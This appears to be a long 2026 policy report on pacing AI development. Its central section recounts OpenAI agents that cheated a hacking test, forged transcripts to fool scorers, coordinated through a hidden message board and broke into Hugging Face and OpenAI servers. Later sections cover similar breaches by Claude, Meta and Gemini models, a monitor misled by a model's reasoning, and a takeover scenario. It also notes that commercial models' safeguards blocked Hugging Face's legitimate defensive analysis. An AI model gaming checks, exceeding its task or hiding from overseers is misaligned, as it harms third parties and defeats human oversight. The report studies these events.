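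In an Associated Press story that ABC News published, Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, said that people "don't tolerate commercial airline crashes" but do tolerate significant failures of AI. Airlines fear losing passengers after a crash, but regulators also certify aircraft and can ground them, and passengers would struggle to judge an engine's safety themselves. The market probably contributes to airline safety, but the example gives little support to the idea that the market could ensure safety alone.

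A slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, which is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully rather than reject it.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks argues that the companies asking for rules are serving their own interests. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge a year later, when Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing.

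*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the warnings are a commercial trick. Company heads such as Amodei gave these warnings before they ran AI companies. Researchers with nothing to gain are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

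This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but Sacks's charge could still be partly right. A sincere company can propose rules that suit it, and can believe in them more firmly because they do. It is therefore better to judge a bill by its contents than by its sponsors' motives. Amodei's proposal does fairly well by that standard, because it keeps companies open to lawsuits and leaves smaller developers alone.

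People who warn about AI and their critics both face accusations about who funds them, but the funding doesn't show how dangerous the next model will be. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

### Trump's statements from September to November

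On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 29 September he signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

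By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump has moved from something like Pinker's position to something closer to Zuckerberg's. He now accepts that AI carries risks but still rejects strong rules to control them. His tone changed much more than his policy, since the accord leaves companies to police themselves and the November speech ruled out "robust" regulation. The term "guardrails" is vague enough to cover a light federal testing law, but it would be hard to stretch to a compulsory speed limit of the kind Amodei wants. A law imposing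 that limit would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

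## What current models have done and what they can do

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both cite the events of 2026, especially OpenAI's July incident. Amodei treats it as a reason to pace development, while others see it as a test that OpenAI failed to secure. Early reports got the agents' main motive wrong, which affects how worrying the incident is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. OpenAI did not pay them, but it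 gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could redact their report.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

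Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they found that they could leave messages for one another in a system that OpenAI provided for installing software, and about 1,200 agents were using it as a message board by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But the paper describing the test, which they had read, led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers, so they spent most of their effort trying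 to fool the scorer.

One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents with plenty of time left recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. In one message, an agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such forgeries, all apparently small trials.

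On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents discovered a way into the company's servers, and hundreds stopped their other work to join the attack. About 700 eventually took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One observed that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." A few agents refused. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it would be a form of manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

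All this work was useless to the agents because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got their answers. They could have submitted the answers they had calculated on the first evening and received full marks.

### The damage and how the attack ended

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers and collected credentials for its databases, code and cloud accounts. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to a company timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents had taken over software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of research servers at OpenAI, though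 OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or products.

The agents could have done far more harm than they did. An ordinary criminal with the same credentials might have demanded a ransom or hidden malicious code in files that other companies download. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they mostly took what looked useful for that. The limited damage is good evidence of their goal but not of how much harm they could have done.

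Luck played a large part in how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an internal alert, and said so publicly on 21 July.

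OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and in early July the agents' activity crashed the software they used for messages. The people who repaired it did not realise what the agents had been doing, so the tests resumed. Since the attack, OpenAI has locked away the research model, delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and begun monitoring the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

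### What remains disputed

The first accounts assumed that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

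Fooling an overseer is much closer to what MIRI fears than copying answers is, but the overseer here was software. The investigators found that the agents reasoned a lot about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about how to hide from people. Their forgeries could still have misled people reading the transcripts.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of 13 to 19 July, when the agents took over the company's research servers, because the investigation stopped on 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that the public evidence does not rule out that agents left hidden copies of themselves running or copied their own model out of the company. Patel doubts that either happened. OpenAI has reported neither, but its account of that week is short.

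The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It sometimes missed data, and in one case it played down plainly malicious conduct. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. If it did mislead them, what happened was probably worse than what they reported.

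People also disagree about how much to blame the models. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had prompted the model to pursue advanced attacks, and that it got out through a flaw in the test environment. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, who returned to the subject in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, saw the incident as more about containment than about an attacker. Some of OpenAI's later tests support him. Using the standard ChatGPT setup made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

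Still, the instructions limited the agents to the specified flaw, and permission to attack one program did not extend to attacking a company. Secure containment would have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed how the agents would act if they found a way out.

This was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents without extreme cost. But the incident met two of their three conditions for one, at least in part: the agents acted against people's wishes, and they had the opportunity. They showed less of the third, capability, since many of their projects failed and they often got in one another's way. The incident is more direct evidence of catastrophic risk, because the same conduct inside a hospital or an electricity company could have done great harm even if the agents were only pursuing a good score.

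### Other breaches during 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company found a fourth in August.

| Model | What it did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the others |
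| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It took credentials and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it realised that the target was real |

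All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the partner's system was connected by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of it. None of the models worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The two victims Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had said in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.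 The research model may have stopped by chance, since it went on attacking in most of the reruns.

The company then built a simulated version of the problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. A 30 percent rate would still be alarming in the real world, but it may overstate the danger because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. A search that began with 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious as the first four.

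Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that a Meta model broke into another company during a test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

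In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay is arguably more worrying than the breach, because the government could not respond until it knew about the incident.

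None of these cases came close to a catastrophe, but together they make it hard to blame one careless company or one badly trained model. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of milder incidents across all the major AI companies. According to Platformer, the UK institute found that every model in one of its studies of cyber tests cheated at least some of the time.

### How well models can attack software

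In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first.

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from tests in which its researchers gave models known flaws in the Firefox web browser and asked them to write working attacks. In several hundred attempts, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The UK AI Security Institute then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-protected company network.

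Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound powerful, and some people suspected it of exaggerating. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. The difference matters for defenders because a model that can only exploit known flaws mostly threatens people who are slow to install updates, while one that can also find new flaws threatens everybody.

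The review appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents found and used several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents worked on the problem for days, and the incident was not a controlled test. But it shows that models can find and use new flaws in real systems, at least when their developer gives them enough computing power.

Better models also help defenders. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Safeguards can therefore slow victims as well as criminals, who can also use open-weight models.

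These abilities are relevant to catastrophic risk. A large cyberattack could cut off electricity or payments for millions of people, and repairs could be very expensive, but civilisation would very probably recover. Extinction would require something more, such as AI systems that keep control of what they have taken over.

### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the more direct route from misuse to mass death, and the evidence on them is more mixed. The best studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

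In a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the group with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group with only the internet. This difference could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been a hindrance.

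*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, found a much bigger effect for work done on a computer. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who could not. Models seem to help a great deal with knowledge and planning, and less with the practical skill of making an experiment work. This fits Pinker's point that intelligence alone cannot replace experiments.

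Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and frontier models have improved enormously since then. The laboratory trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what today's models could do for a novice, or for a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. Neither study measured the second case, which may be more dangerous.

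### What the developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in regular reports. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". An early version of that model had broken into real systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it made the rating without important evidence. The rating may still have been right, because the released version had received more training.

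In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the tests, in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened environment to see whether it would use files or credentials from outside. It did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

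The word "low" describes only the risk from what Mythos 5.2 might do on its own initiative. It doesn't cover what a criminal might do with the model, or the risk from its successors or other companies' models. It also isn't quantified. If "low" meant a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, many people might accept that for a single model. But for 50 such models, if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 percent.

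OpenAI's judgments are harder to compare because it mainly rates how dangerous a model's abilities would be without safeguards, and then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Since July 2025 it has treated its strongest models as highly capable in biology. Astra may have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, which is the highest on OpenAI's scale. After the July incident, the company added that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI seems to use that phrase more loosely than Bengio and colleagues do, but the statement is still striking because it is about models the company has already built.

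Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro was more reassuring. It found that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, although the model had crossed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The report predates both the release of Gemini 4 and the news of Gemini's three break-ins.

No developer's report describes a current model as a threat to human survival. Each company has an interest in reaching that conclusion, though METR reached a similar one about Anthropic's mid-July models after seeing confidential evidence. These assessments support the common view that no model in use today could end civilisation, but they do not cover the next few generations of models.

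### A set of contained failures, or a preview

The reassuring interpretation is that the breaches of 2026 were ordinary security failures, and that developers are learning to handle AI agents as a new kind of hazardous equipment. The breaches happened in hacking tests, mostly with safeguards switched off, and did little damage. The models were still pursuing something close to their assigned task. Companies have since isolated their test systems better and increased monitoring, and newer Claude models misbehave much less often in tests designed to catch this behaviour.

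This is right only if developers apply their safeguards everywhere, including in research that no customer sees. OpenAI had monitoring that could have caught its agents in July, but was not using it on that test. The safeguards also have to keep working as models improve. When Anthropic ran one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation, so it raised no alarm. The word "contained" also overstates how well an attack was controlled when the victim discovered it first.

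After the investigation, Cotra wrote in a post quoted by Platformer that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She sees it as a preview of something much worse. She expects that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up and sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As more work was handed to AI, the group might gain control of how the company developed future models. In *Import AI 471* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people do.

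Cotra's percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring how close AI is to a takeover. The scenario also requires several things that were not seen in July. The agents would have to pursue a goal that lasts beyond a test, whereas most of the July agents were trying to get a passing score. They would have to recruit newer models that developers had trained specifically to resist recruitment, which OpenAI is now trying to do. They would also have to hide from human investigators for months, which the July agents barely attempted.

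The July agents showed that a group can carry on a project after its members stop running. The project's founder passed its notes to a successor, and later agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the methods they found there. A hidden operation would need this ability, among others, to last, and nobody had set out to teach it. OpenAI thinks the behavior came from training agents to work together on legitimate tasks, which companies will want to keep doing because teams of agents are useful.

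Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, more incidents should follow. Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover is an extreme version of this prediction. However, a year with few reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that fewer incidents occurred or that agents had learned to deceive investigators.

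## How much AI is speeding up its own development

A pause that begins only after a clear warning has to leave people enough time to act, and parliaments and treaty negotiators won't work faster just because models improve faster. Suppose the first clear warning comes when, at the old speed of progress, a model that nobody could control is two years away. If progress has doubled in speed by then, people have one year to respond. If the speed doubles again six months after the warning, they have nine months in total.

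The main reason to expect such a speed-up is that AI models now do part of the research used to develop newer models. Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how large that part is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September, and OpenAI published a second report under the same title on 18 November. The second estimates how often agents finish a research task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need for the task:

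| Time a person would need | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Better models may not explain the whole improvement, because researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents and may have learned what agents are good at. Success also varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

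The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. These figures measure how much AI was used, not what it achieved. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 days as more than three days of research output, but an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to this count as one that spends eight hours finding a better way to train models.

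Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to the company's own index. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness, but a modest bias could hardly produce a rise that large.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this probably means individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. If coding had been half of their work and the other half could not be sped up, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limited them less than this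 or that much of the extra code is worth little.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures results more directly, though the company redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

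Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The underlying finding covers only the well-specified tasks that benchmarks contain, and research with vague goals may not have sped up as much.

Progress can also accelerate without help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of ability began rising faster around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The acceleration in the other three came from a change in how people trained and ran models, at a time when AI agents could do little research.

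### Pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If that probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

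*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls along a power law as developers increase compute, data and model size. Under a simple power law, if compute grows by the same factor each year, loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last.

OpenAI's loss, by contrast, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026) published them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they help competitors, because he wants developers to share a measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

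The rapid fall in perplexity may have a more ordinary explanation than AI's help with research. OpenAI's pretraining had barely advanced for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the timing well. If it is the whole explanation, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas, so its next few models will help test it. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, but doubts that it is. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

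Even an accurate loss figure is an imperfect guide to danger. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, makes the same point about what loss omits. A company that promised not to go below a certain loss could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Loss also doesn't measure what a model will do with its abilities. For example, no loss figure would have revealed that OpenAI's July agents were willing to attack another company.

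### When progress would run away

The fear behind all these measurements is that recursive self-improvement will run away. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Progress runs away only if each gain in ability speeds up research by more than the cost of the next gain rises. Suppose that each gain makes research *s* times faster, and that the next gain takes *c* times as much work. Then

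time to the next gain = time to the last gain × *c* / *s*

| Gain | Accelerating (*s* = 2, *c* = 1.5) | Levelling off (*s* = 1.5, *c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 21.3 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 28.4 months |

In the accelerating case, the formula fits an unlimited number of gains into 48 months, so in reality something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress. In the other case, AI still makes research 50% faster with every gain, yet progress slows. Showing that AI speeds up research therefore doesn't prove that progress will run away, because that also depends on *c*. The companies' public figures are mostly about *s*.

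Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If both had contributed equally, doubling the total without faster growth in compute would take methods that improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
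2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, so by now the figure may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra thinks matches surprisingly well. If the acceleration keeps compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year, according to what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation.

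The match is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. A tenfold speed-up also requires that the work AI can't speed up used to take less than a tenth of researchers' time. At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the tenfold estimate is much too high for Anthropic, Cotra's reasoning suggests that the company's progress has not really doubled, or that something other than AI accounts for more of the increase.

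### What could slow the loop

OpenAI expects compute to become a bigger obstacle as other obstacles disappear, and its experience in August supports this. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems, and the share of its chips doing reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent over the following week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed. If they had been short of experiments to run, more of the chips would have sat idle. But METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that this limit is not yet decisive.

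Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so AI might find fewer useful ones if compute stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but expects the effect to be small. That conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

Experiments take time even when agents plan them instantly. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. In August, OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher, but it also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

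Progress may also depend more on data than on model designs. In small-scale tests, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) found that better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI system that was good only at inventing designs would therefore miss the larger source of gains. This would not do much to stop AI from speeding up its own development if it can also select and write good training data.

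The evidence that human judgement still matters is better, but it may not hold for long. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents have poor research judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". People also have to check what AI produces. In October, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model the day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

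### Forecasts of automated research

Nobody can calculate from this evidence when the obstacles will be overcome, so the debate relies heavily on forecasts, which differ by years. In February, METR published a simple model by Kwa that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Cotra's naive extrapolation in November implied superintelligence by late 2027, much sooner than most researchers outside the companies have projected.

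Kwa's model predates METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, so the same method might now give an earlier date. Forecasters with good records have also greatly underestimated AI progress before, as they did with the Mathematical Olympiad, but one error does not show that today's forecasts underestimate it too.

Extending a past trend can produce a forecast that is too high or too low. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Extending the 2024 rate would therefore have given too low a forecast. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company's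 growth was speeding up.

However, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If they do, extrapolating from this year's rapid gains could give too early a date.

### How much warning to expect

People may also recognise a warning late. METR thinks Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it published that judgment on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At twice the earlier speed, those 16 weeks would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

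Such delays could get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Other METR researchers report that recent models are getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of ability. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because advanced models can manipulate it and sometimes complete complex tasks without it.

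OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met its previous target, a system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026, though it relied on its own measurements. If OpenAI meets the next target roughly on time, governments have about 15 months to prepare for a pause before AI can do much of the research by itself. That is not long enough for Buterin's chip switches, which could not cut compute by 90 percent before late 2028. If progress levels off, governments will have longer, but they may not know which case they are in until much of the 15 months has passed.

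## What would trigger a pause under existing rules

AI companies wrote most of the rules on when to stop developing a model. Governments have added some duties since 2025, but these mostly require companies to publish and follow such rules.

### One threshold from test to response

A capability threshold has three parts: a named ability, a way to tell whether a model has it, and a response the company must make if it does. In August 2026, OpenAI applied all three to Astra, a model it had not yet released.

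OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous ability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

In the first week of August, OpenAI's tests of its Astra model showed large gains in coding and hacking. After consulting experts, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had Critical capabilities, so the threshold applied before anyone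 had proof, at the risk of a false alarm.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

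OpenAI responded within a day, faster than any regulator could have. But the company set the standard, judged whether its work met it and decided when that work could resume, so a halt on those terms can be very short.

### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also use capability thresholds, but the consequences differ.

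| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
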